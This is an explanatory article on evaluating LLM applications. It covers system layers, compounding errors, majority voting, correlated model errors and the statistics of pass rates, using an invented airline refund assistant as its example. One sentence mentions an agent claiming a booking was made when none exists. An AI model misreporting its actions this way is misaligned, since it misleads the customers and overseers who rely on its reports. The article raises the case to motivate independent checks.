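# Testing applications built on large language models: why the whole product can behave differently from the model inside it

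## What an LLM application adds to the model inside it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. An LLM application is a finished product that contains one, such as a chatbot like ChatGPT, a coding assistant, or the help desk on a shop's website. The software around the model determines what text the model receives, how many times it runs, which databases and programs it can reach, and how much of its output the user sees. Testing an LLM application means measuring how the whole product behaves.

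Strictly speaking, "model" means only the trained network, identified by its weights (the numbers fixed by training), and everything else belongs to the application. Many published scores come from test questions sent through an API (application programming interface), which lets programmers' software send requests to a company's model. The public mostly reaches the same companies' models through a chat interface, meaning a website or an app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions both ways and found that accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API.

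### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns those scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. It then appends that token to the text and runs the model again, so a 200-token answer takes 200 draws.

A setting called temperature controls how often the draw lands on something other than the likeliest token. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature *T* is

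$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no", with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30 at *T* = 1. The probabilities become about 0.84 and 0.16 at *T* = 0.5, and about 0.60 and 0.40 at *T* = 2. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of "yes" approaches 1. A related setting, top-p, limits the choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

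A model can give a range of possible answers to the same question, and a single test shows only one of them. Setting the temperature to zero narrows the range but doesn't reliably produce the same answer every time. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025), from Google, traces the variation to randomness in the computation, chains of several model calls, and outside data that change between requests.

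### An invented airline, and the vocabulary

In an invented example, an airline offers a refund assistant on its website. The airline rents a model through a provider's API and has written the rest itself. A customer types, "You cancelled my flight to Lisbon. I had a Saver ticket, €214. Do I get my money back?" The assistant searches the airline's policy documents for a relevant passage and calls the model to draft an answer from it. It then calls the model again to check the draft against the passage, and runs the result through a filter before the customer sees anything.

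Retrieval means searching documents and pasting the results into the model's input. A system prompt is the standing instructions that the airline places before the customer's message, such as "Be polite. Use only the policy passage." A tool call is model output in a fixed format that names a program and its inputs, such as a booking lookup and a reservation number. The software runs the program and adds the result to the model's input. A filter is a program, sometimes a small model itself, that inspects text on its way in or out and passes, alters or blocks it.

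Some applications let the model make many tool calls in a loop, working towards a goal. People call such a system an agent, and the software that runs the loop is its harness: the prompts, the tools, the rules for retrying and for trimming old text. Anyone who tests an agent tests the harness and the model together, a point that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* builds into its definitions. (Anthropic is the company behind the Claude models.)

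An LLM judge is a model that grades an answer, given the question and a marking scheme. Judges can grade free-form answers that a word-by-word comparison could not, but Rudd and colleagues list biases towards long answers, lists, answers in particular positions in a comparison, and the judge's own output. Anthropic recommends calibrating judges against human graders. Its sample test for a refund agent uses a judge to grade empathy and clarity, and ordinary code to check whether the database shows the refund as processed. This split is sensible because an agent can output "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists.

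### One request, layer by layer

Wang and colleagues list nine layers at which a chat interface and an API can treat the same request differently. The Lisbon question passes through all nine. The airline runs some of these layers, and the provider runs others.

The application first processes the customer's input. The web form may cut off a long message, and if the customer attaches a photo of the cancellation notice, software has to encode it for the model, which can introduce errors. According to its *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fixed an image-encoding bug on 25 September that had degraded image understanding in two of its models, and advised developers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

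Next, software identifies the account and picks a model to serve it. The airline might send short questions to a cheap model and long ones to an expensive one. Chat products also switch between models. OpenAI's *Model release notes* (2026) state that from March, paying ChatGPT users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking would get the smaller GPT-5.4 mini instead. A heavy user could ask the same question twice in an afternoon and get answers from two different models.

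The application sends the conversation history with each new message, because the model's weights keep nothing from one call to the next. Some products also store facts about the user. If the airline's software drops the oldest messages to save space, and the customer mentioned the cancellation only at the start, the model will draft an answer suited to a passenger who changed plans.

The model also receives instructions that the customer never sees. A seemingly harmless line in the system prompt, such as "keep answers under forty words", could cause the model to leave out the deadline for claims. The provider may also have placed its own instructions ahead of the airline's.

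Sampling settings include temperature and top-p. Many current models also have a reasoning budget, which limits how much working text the model generates before it answers. With a tight budget, the model might answer from the general rule for Saver tickets before its working text reaches the exception for cancelled flights.

The serving hardware can also affect the model's output. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and a different batch can change the order of the arithmetic and so the rounding in the last digits. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice. Outsiders cannot observe any of this. Rudd and colleagues warn that a team measuring its system only in quiet evening hours may miss variation that appears under heavy load.

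A snapshot is one dated version of a model. Developers can usually request either a particular snapshot or an alias, which is a name that the provider may point at new weights. OpenAI's *chat-latest* page recommends using snapshots to keep behaviour consistent, but chat-latest is an alias, and the page lists no dated version of it. OpenAI updated chat-latest on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so an airline that relied on it would have changed models three times without changing its own code.

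Tools supply the facts the model works from. If the search returns the passage on Saver tickets but misses the one on cancellations, the model will draft a refusal of the refund, and the second call won't catch the error because it checks the draft against the same passage. A broken search can also go unnoticed. Many airlines refund cancelled flights, so the model may answer correctly from its training, and the fault will stay hidden until a customer asks about a rule specific to this airline. Rudd and colleagues therefore advise grading the retrieved text itself and comparing results with and without it.

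Output processing comes last and includes formatting, links and filters. Suppose the airline's lawyers do not want the assistant to promise sums of money, so the filter deletes any sentence containing a euro figure. The model drafts, "Saver tickets are normally non-refundable. Because we cancelled your flight, you will get the full €214 back." The filter deletes the second sentence, so the customer reads only the first and gives up on money that the airline owes.

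Every part of this chain worked as intended. The search found the right passages, the draft was correct, the second call rightly passed it, and the filter followed its specification. No test of the model alone would catch the failure, because the model's answer was right. Separate tests of the search, the checking call and the filter could all pass too. The failure is visible only in the final text the customer reads.

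### An API is a deployed system too

A vendor's API adds something to the model, so a score obtained through it is not a score for the bare model. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) describes the API as the vendor's thinnest deployment and the consumer app as the full one.

In August 2025, the software developer Simon Willison sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through the API and got the correct date back (*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, 2025). The model's weights were fixed months earlier and could not contain that date, so something between Willison and the model had supplied it. When he added the system prompt "speak french", he got the same date in French, so his instruction had been added to the hidden ones without replacing them.

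Providers also withhold controls and add checks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't accept custom temperature or top-p values. During supported agent work, a monitoring system can also stop a conversation for review. In November, OpenAI began selling "healthcare configurations" through the API under names such as gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare. That name refers to a model plus a harness for clinical questions, though it looks like the name of a model alone. Web searches in this configuration go to a dedicated index of medical sources.

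Anthropic's Fable models have the same safeguard in the company's apps and through its API, but a blocked request is handled differently in each. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers (automatic filters that sort text into categories) check each request along with everything else that goes into the model, including files, stored memory and search results. In the apps, a blocked request on virology goes by default to the less capable Opus 5, and the user is notified. Through the API, the developer has to set up that fallback; otherwise the request returns a stop code and no answer.

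Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* notes that a classifier's block and the model's own refusal are both labelled "refusal", and only a further field identifies the classifier. A tester who counts refusals without checking that field will attribute the classifier's blocks, whether appropriate or excessive, to the model.

An application can also have restrictions that its provider doesn't disclose. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had walked back a policy that covertly limited the use of Fable 5 for AI research, after an outcry within hours of the model's release. While the policy stood, a researcher testing Fable 5 on such work could not be sure whether a poor result came from the model or from a hidden restriction. Anthropic's help page now lists some frontier model development among the topics that trigger a visible switch.

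Testers can remove most of this uncertainty by running a model with published weights on their own machines, though their serving software and prompts can still affect its output.

### What audits examine, and what they miss

An audit is a systematic, independent examination of a system or an organisation, with the results reported to people who need them. Early AI audits looked at particular uses, such as recruitment or medical diagnosis. General-purpose models made that awkward, because one company trains the model and thousands of others build on it. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) proposed three kinds of audit in *Auditing large language models*. A governance audit examines the procedures, incentives and risk management of the company that develops the model. A model audit tests the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a product. An application audit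 examines each product built on the model, and continues after launch. The results of each audit were meant to inform the others, so that product auditors could use weaknesses found in the model to decide where to look, and the developer would re-examine its own procedures when products had problems.

Mökander and colleagues called the choice between auditing models and auditing products a false dichotomy. Model audits needed defending at the time, because harm happens in products. But supply chains can have checks at several stages, and some problems, such as badly sourced training data, are easier to deal with upstream than in every product downstream.

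Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that auditors now examine models, single components in isolation, or finished applications without looking inside, and neglect how the components affect one another. They call this interaction the cascade. They sort what components do to a request into five types, and the airline's assistant has all of them: retrieval adds information, the system prompt changes how the model behaves, conversation history brings in the individual user, the filter restricts, and formatting alters the presentation. Although each may be harmless alone, they can strengthen, cancel or reverse one another, as the euro filter reversed a correct draft.

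The paper's example is a mental-health chatbot that a company offers its staff. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside classification service labels the combined text "crisis". The software then passes a crisis plan to the model, which generates a matching therapeutic reply, and a formal report is filed. The application has treated a passing remark as a crisis, and it is hard to tell which component made the mistake.

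An audit of the finished product might well catch this fault, but Neumann and Singh argue that the audit would struggle to explain it. The database, the classifier, the model and the chatbot may belong to four organisations, each of which sees only its own part, so the people who could fix the fault may not know that it is theirs. The argument is persuasive but limited, because it rests on a brief survey of the literature and on hypothetical cases. It establishes that such failures can happen and that common audit designs are poorly suited to diagnosing them, but the paper offers no measurements of how often they happen. Neumann and Singh present cascade audits as a complement to model tests, not a replacement.

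Model tests are still worth keeping, partly because they are faster. Wang and colleagues started from six general benchmarks with 28,659 questions in total. To avoid overloading the chat sites, they limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours. One pass through the full set would have taken about 24 days at that pace, so they cut it to 858 questions. Through an API, a tester can send questions in large batches. API tests are also easier to repeat, whereas a test through a website can break when the page changes and may violate terms of service that restrict automated use.

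The other reason to test the model itself is that every application built on it inherits the safety training in its weights, as Steel and colleagues point out, so a weakness found there is relevant to all of those products. The airline cannot retrain the model, and it would be wasteful for a thousand such firms to discover the same flaw separately. Testing the model works best for what Mökander and colleagues call "predictably transferable" characteristics, which shape the products built on a model in foreseeable ways.

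The main dispute is over how much of a model's API performance carries over predictably to the application. If the added layers took the same few points off every model's score, the airline could choose between two models on their API results and ignore the layers. But if a system prompt or filter hurts one model and helps another, those results could lead the airline to choose the wrong one. Finding out which happens requires experiments, because reasoning about architecture can't settle it.

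In the meantime, a firm can test at more than one level. Rudd and colleagues recommend testing components separately, each with its own test set, as well as testing the whole system. They also recommend measuring intermediate outputs, since poor quality early in a chain carries through to the end. The airline would need one set of questions for the search, another for the drafting call with the right passage supplied, and a third for the finished assistant, and it would save every intermediate text. The Lisbon question would fail only in the finished assistant. The saved draft would still contain the sentence missing from the final answer, so the airline could trace the fault to the filter.

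## How errors combine when an application makes several calls

Once the airline has tested its search, its drafting call and its filter separately, it can use those scores to estimate how often the finished assistant will succeed. The calculation is simple if the parts fail independently, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. But parts that share a model, an input or a hard question often fail together, so the true success rate can be higher or lower than the calculated rate, depending on how the application combines its calls.

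### Steps that must all succeed

To answer the Lisbon customer, the assistant might have to look up the booking, find the right policy passage, draft a correct answer and get it through the filter intact. If each step works 95% of the time and any one failure ruins the reply, the chance of success is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 81.5%. With *n* steps that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of success is $p^n$. At 95% per step, that is 60% for ten steps and 36% for twenty.

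Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the number of steps *H* at which the success rate drops to a chosen level *s*:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the application's chance of getting every step right falls below 50% at the 14th step. At 99% per step, that happens at the 69th. A gain of four percentage points, which would look modest in a test of single steps, lets the application handle tasks about five times as long with the same chance of success.

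The formula assumes that steps are independent, that *p* stays constant and that nothing repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested whether *p* stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers, then asked them, turn after turn, to look up a word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was getting the total right less than half the time. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the conversation history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Qwen3 models that generate working text before answering did not have this problem. Many current models work that way, so this cause probably matters less now, but a wrong booking number from step one will still cause errors in every later step that uses it.

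The airline's assistant can also succeed more often than it would if failures at each step were independent. If each of the four steps fails on 5% of requests, the assistant succeeds 80% of the time when the failures never overlap, and 95% of the time when they always hit the same requests. Independent failures would give 81.5%, near the bottom of that range. Multiplying component scores therefore underestimates the success rate when a few odd requests cause most of the failures at every step.

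Compounding errors may not fully explain a poor result from a long chain of calls. *Less Is More* (2026) compared designs for a chatbot that answers questions about program code. With the same Qwen model, an agent that took 4.8 steps on average got 25.0% of results right, while a simpler design got 58.3%. The paper suggests compounding as the explanation and calculates that 90% accuracy per step would give roughly 59% over such a run. But compounding alone would reduce accuracy to 25% only if each step succeeded about three times in four. The paper also describes agents that chose tools returning too much data or looped without converging, and it acknowledges that the experiment did not isolate the cause.

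### Checking and retrying

Say a checker spots a fraction *d* of a step's wrong outputs and triggers one retry, which succeeds with probability *r*. If the checker never rejects a correct output, the step's success rate rises from *p* to

$$p + (1-p)\,d\,r$$

With a perfect checker and one retry that is as likely to succeed as a fresh attempt, each step's success rate rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the success rate for all four steps together is 99.0%. If the checker catches only half the errors, the four-step rate is 89.9%.

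Both figures are generous, because a retry faces the same request that the first attempt got wrong, often with the failed attempt still in the model's input. Unaided recovery can be rare. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a judge model to review runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two agent benchmarks, and reported that the agent later recovered from 18.7% of its faulty steps. Substituting that figure for *dr* gives the airline's four steps a success rate of 84.7%, about three points higher than with no recovery. A larger model might well recover more often.

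Real checkers also reject some correct outputs. Each false alarm triggers an extra call, and the retry may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Voting over repeated calls

An application can instead send the same question several times and return the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method for models that write out their reasoning, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 outputs per question and counted only the final answers. They expected correct reasoning to reach the same answer more often than mistaken reasoning does. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5% right with a single output and 74.4% with this method. Software must be able to tell when two answers match, so the method suits answers like "€214" better than a paragraph of advice.

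The probability of winning a vote is easiest to derive when only two answers are possible. With three independent calls, the right answer wins if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Voting makes the most common answer more likely to be chosen, even when that answer is wrong. If a single call answers a test question correctly 80% of the time, taking the majority answer from three independent calls raises accuracy to 89.6%. If a single call is correct only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers accuracy to 35.2%.

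Now take a test in which 70% of items are at 80% and the other 30% are at 40%.

| Calls per item | Items at 80% | Items at 40% | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 73.3% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 26.7% | 76.6% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 15.4% | 74.6% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.1% | 70.6% |

The score peaks at nine calls and then sinks towards 70%, the share of items on which the right answer is the favourite. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, explain why. Two extra votes can change the result only if the first *K* votes (an odd number) were split by a single vote and both new ones go to the losing side. Adding up the ways this can help and hurt gives the change in an item's success rate:

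$$\binom{K}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m}\,(2p-1), \qquad m = \frac{K+1}{2}$$

The last factor is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below. With more calls, the middle factor shrinks faster for the 80% items, where $p(1-p)$ is 0.16, than for the 40% items, where it is 0.24. Close votes on the easier items soon become rare, so the gains on those items run out while accuracy on the harder items is still falling. When the number of calls rises from seven to nine, the easier items add 0.96 points to the overall score and the harder ones subtract 0.70. From nine to eleven, the easier items add 0.55 and the harder ones subtract 0.60.

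Chen and colleagues found the same rise and fall when GPT-3.5 fact-checked 500 claims. On one claim, a single call gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so adding more calls to the vote made the wrong verdict nearly certain. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a large vote with less than half the votes, provided it is more common than each wrong answer. For example, a right answer at 40% will win if the other 60% is spread evenly over six different mistakes. Testers therefore need to record which wrong answers come back as well as how many.

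The same year, Li et al. (2024) reported in *More Agents Is All You Need* that performance scales with the number of answers sampled and voted on. The two results are compatible, since scores on a test will keep improving for a long time as answers are added if the right answer gets the most votes on most items.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a task of that kind. They split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks into 1,048,575 single moves, gave each model call one move, and sampled answers until one led by *k* votes. If a single call is right with probability *p* and has one wrong rival, the right move wins with probability

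$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

If each call is correct 99.9% of the time, a run of a million moves without voting would almost certainly fail. Requiring each chosen answer to lead by three votes raises the chance of a flawless run to about 99.9%. With that setting, gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, completed the puzzle without an error.

Even here, some moves were much harder than the rest. Based on the average error rate, Meyerson and colleagues expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two moves. They found many more such moves when they accepted long or badly formatted answers. Their system therefore discarded those answers and sampled again, but one move still took 18 rounds.

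### Voting over different models

If three models from different companies are each right on 80% of items and make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote among them is right on 89.6%. Models trained differently may make different errors, so when one is wrong, the other two can outvote it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. Better models may therefore provide less of the diversity that voting among models depends on.

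A formula for the noise in a vote translates such overlap into a number of useful votes. If *N* voters are each right with probability *p*, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

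Independent voters would have only the fraction at the front. The *N* voters therefore reduce noise as well as this many independent ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. On one dataset, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On another, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. People often disagreed on the test items, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

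Ambiguity is less likely to explain the shared errors in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). For 98.4% of its multiple-choice questions, at least one of 15 models chose the right answer. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

Averaging repeated calls to one model reduces the random scatter in its answers but leaves its average error in place. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Each model's answers scattered almost independently around its own average for an item, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. But those averages were wrong, and two models' average errors across the items correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that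 limit the effect of extreme values. Adding other models therefore helps only to the extent that their average errors differ.

Choosing models for their diversity helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions. The largest drop, 4.3 per 100, was on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, but there the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and got slightly fewer right.

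Models inside one application also share whatever the application feeds them, so even a unanimous vote can rest on the wrong policy passage.

### A second model as checker

The same problem affects an application that uses one model to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ are wrong together:

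$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If the airline's drafting model and its checking model each get 10% of questions wrong, and their errors are independent, 1% of replies will contain a mistake that the checker misses. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 4.2%. The checker then misses more than four in ten bad drafts, even though it gets 90% of questions right.

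Buying the checker from another company may do little to reduce the errors that both models make. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models that judged true and false claims, using classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, largely because some models were much more accurate than others. The airline would do better to choose the most accurate checker it can get and to measure joint errors on its own questions.

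### Routing, and picking the best draft

When a router picks the model for each request, the application's success rate is the average of each model's success rate on the requests it receives, weighted by its share of the traffic. The models' overall scores are not enough to calculate this. Suppose half the requests are easy and half are hard. A cheap model gets 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right, while an expensive model gets 95% and 85%. Sending easy requests to the cheap model and hard ones to the expensive model gives 90%, the same as using the expensive model for everything. Splitting requests evenly at random gives 85%, and sending hard requests to the cheap model and easy ones to the expensive model gives 80%.

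Josef Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if all the models are wrong on the same fraction $\beta$ of requests, no router or vote that returns one of their answers can be right more often than $1-\beta$. On a mix of benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and at least one model was right on 96.7% of questions, so a perfect router could gain 4.4 points. A trained router scored 90.6% on held-out questions, against 90.1% for the best single model, a difference that could easily be chance. When Chen used GPT-5-mini as the router, it chose the best overall model every time. The wording of a question apparently reveals little about which model will answer it correctly.

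A cascade is a router that tries a cheap model first and calls an expensive one if a confidence score or checker rejects the answer. Developers often test cascades on stored outputs, so the expensive model's answer already exists when the router makes its choice. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *CascadeLedger* that a faulty test can let the router use that answer, or even the answer key, before paying for the call. The final answers and recorded costs may still look normal. When they deliberately corrupted comparisons and then recalculated them from clean records, 34% of the conclusions about quality and cost changed.

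Best-of-*n* selection makes several drafts and uses a checker to pick one. If each draft is right 40% of the time, at least one of ten independent drafts will be right 99.4% of the time. Suppose an imperfect checker accepts 90% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones, and the application returns the first draft accepted. Out of 100 drafts, the checker accepts 36 of the 40 right ones and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, so an accepted draft is right 75% of the time. Making a thousand drafts would not raise that figure. In their work on self-consistency, Wang, Wei and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among outputs worked better than ranking them by the probability the model assigned to them.

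### When the tester does the averaging

Testers also repeat calls, but they average the results to estimate how often the application's answer will be right, whereas a vote inside the application changes the answer the customer receives. Wang, Wei and colleagues did both: their system voted over 40 outputs per question, and they repeated the whole procedure ten times and averaged the scores. Their 74.4% is the score of a system that makes 40 calls per question. In the worked example above, a tester who took the majority answer from nine runs would report 77% for a product that makes one call per customer and is right 68% of the time.

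An average over models measures how well a typical model in the set does the task, which might interest a regulator or a researcher. The airline's customers will use one particular model, or a mixture set by the router, so the relevant score is the one for that model or mixture.

A tester may also average scores from several models used as graders. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and clarity. On average, two models' rankings correlated at only 0.52. Averaging all seven models' scores made the rankings stable enough by a conventional standard on ten measures, but made the scores themselves stable enough on only five. Similarly, a panel of LLM judges might reliably rank one assistant's answers as clearer than another's, even if its scores are not stable enough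 to show that either deserves 8 out of 10.

Shared errors also bias the grades when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the marking key for other models. Models less accurate than this judge received inflated scores, because the judge marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own mistakes.

### Success at least once, and success every time

Two measures describe what happens over several attempts at the same item. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If attempts on an item succeed independently with probability *p*, then

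$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

and the score for a test is the average over its items. Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can run four candidate programs and keep the one that works. Pass^*k* is more relevant to the airline, where four customers with the same question should all get the right answer.

Two applications can both score 80% on a single run but differ in consistency. One may pass the same 80% of items every time and always fail the rest, while the other passes each item 80% of the time.

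| | Steady application | Erratic application |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@4 | 80% | 99.8% |
| Pass^4 | 80% | 41% |
| Majority of nine calls, two possible answers | 80% | 98% |

Voting or retrying would fix most of the erratic application's failures but none of the steady one's. The steady application needs a better model, better retrieval or a corrected prompt. The airline cannot tell from a single run which of the two it has.

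Raising the overall score to the power *k* gives the correct pass^*k* only when every item has the same success rate. The result is 41% for both applications, which is right only for the erratic one. In the earlier test, with items at 80% and 40%, the overall score is 68% and its fourth power is 21%. The true pass^4 is 29%, because the successes cluster on the easier items. For the same reason, the true pass@4 is 96%, compared with 99% when calculated from the overall score.

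Even for a single item, independence depends on when and how the attempts take place. If the application stores and reuses its replies, four attempts may amount to one. Four attempts within a minute will probably use the same snapshot and search index, whereas four customers who ask over a month may get different versions of both. A tester who wants pass^4 for those customers has to spread the attempts over a similar period.

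## How to estimate an application's pass rate from repeated runs

Suppose the airline writes 200 test questions, asks its refund assistant each one once, and finds that 160 replies pass, for a measured pass rate of 80%. Repeating the test would probably give a slightly different figure, because the assistant may answer the same question differently and another set of 200 questions might be easier or harder. Running the same questions several times and averaging the results reduces the first kind of variation but has no effect on the second.

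### The variance formula

An item's success rate is the share of runs that would pass if the airline repeated that item many times. If the assistant always passes 144 of the 200 items, always fails 24, and passes each of the other 32 half the time, the average success rate is 80%.

Between-item variance measures how widely the items' success rates spread around their 80% average. The mean squared distance from that average is 0.12, and most of it comes from the 24 items that always fail.

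Within-item variance measures how much the result for the same item changes from run to run. An item with success rate *p* contributes $p(1-p)$, which is zero if the item always passes or always fails, and 0.25 if it passes half the time. The average over the 200 items is 0.04.

If the airline runs each of *N* items *R* times, the variance of the measured pass rate is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}\right)$$

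where $\sigma_b^2$ is the between-item variance and $\sigma_w^2$ the within-item variance. *R* divides only the within-item variance, because asking a hard question five times doesn't make it a more typical question. *N* divides both.

The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate. If the airline repeated the whole test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

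| Design | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one run | 2.8 points | 74.5% to 85.5% |
| 200 items, five runs | 2.5 points | 75.0% to 85.0% |
| 200 items, unlimited runs | 2.4 points | 75.2% to 84.8% |
| 400 items, one run | 2.0 points | 76.1% to 83.9% |

Doubling the number of questions helps more than repeating the original ones any number of times. It also takes only 400 answers, compared with 1,000 for five runs of the original suite.

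Repeated runs help more when the application passes many of the items on some runs and fails them on others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The within-item variance is then 1/6 and the between-item variance 1/12, so a second run of every item cuts the variance of the estimated pass rate by a third, and unlimited runs would cut it by two thirds. In the airline's suite, unlimited runs would cut it by only a quarter.

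The airline can't tell from a single run which kind of suite it has. For pass-or-fail results, the between-item and within-item variances always add up to the pass rate times the failure rate, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and one run gives only that total. In the previous section's example, the 0.16 was all between items for the steady application and all within items for the erratic one. With a second run, the airline can estimate the within-item variance as half the share of items on which the two runs disagree. Two runs of its suite would disagree on about 16 items, or 8%, which gives a within-item variance of 0.04.

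To get the standard error from real results, a tester averages the runs for each item, then divides the standard deviation of those averages by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of items. This includes both the variation between items and the variation between runs of the same item, without separating them. Keeping each item's results separate also lets the tester calculate pass^*k*.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make repeated answers more alike. Suppose that each question in the evenly spread example is true-or-false and the model answers with one token. At temperature zero the model always gives the likelier answer, so each item either always passes or always fails. The within-item variance falls to zero, but the between-item variance triples to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce that. The pass rate can change too. If the success rates had been spread evenly from 1/3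 to 1, the average would rise from 67% to 75%. Unless the airline also lowered the temperature for customers, it would be testing different settings from the ones they use.

### When only these 200 items matter

The formula treats the 200 items as a sample of the questions customers might ask. But suppose the airline's lawyers have listed 200 refund cases that the assistant must handle, and the airline wants to know how often it handles those. No other questions are relevant, so the between-item variance drops out:

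$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NR}$$

Increasing the number of runs from one to five now cuts the standard error from 1.4 points to 0.6, whereas repetition barely helped before.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, the US standards institute, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second, so a tester has to decide which one a report is about.

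NIST also found that results can vary in different ways on tasks with the same average score. A group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. Repeated runs of the same question gave more consistent results on the table task than on the logic task, but results differed more from one table question to another. Extra runs would therefore steady the score more on the logic task.

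Neither interval accounts for an unrepresentative test suite. If staff wrote the questions, and real customers write longer and angrier ones, the interval describes performance only on questions like those the staff wrote.

### Why pooling all the runs gives the wrong interval

After five runs of 200 items, the airline has 1,000 results. If it treated them as 1,000 independent trials, it would calculate a standard error of $\sqrt{0.16/1000}$, or 1.3 points. The correct figure is 2.5 points for customers' questions in general and 0.6 points for the 200 listed cases.

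The calculation fails because runs of the same item resemble one another. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

It is 0 if every item has the same success rate, and 1 if runs of the same item always agree. For the airline's suite it is 0.12/0.16 = 0.75.

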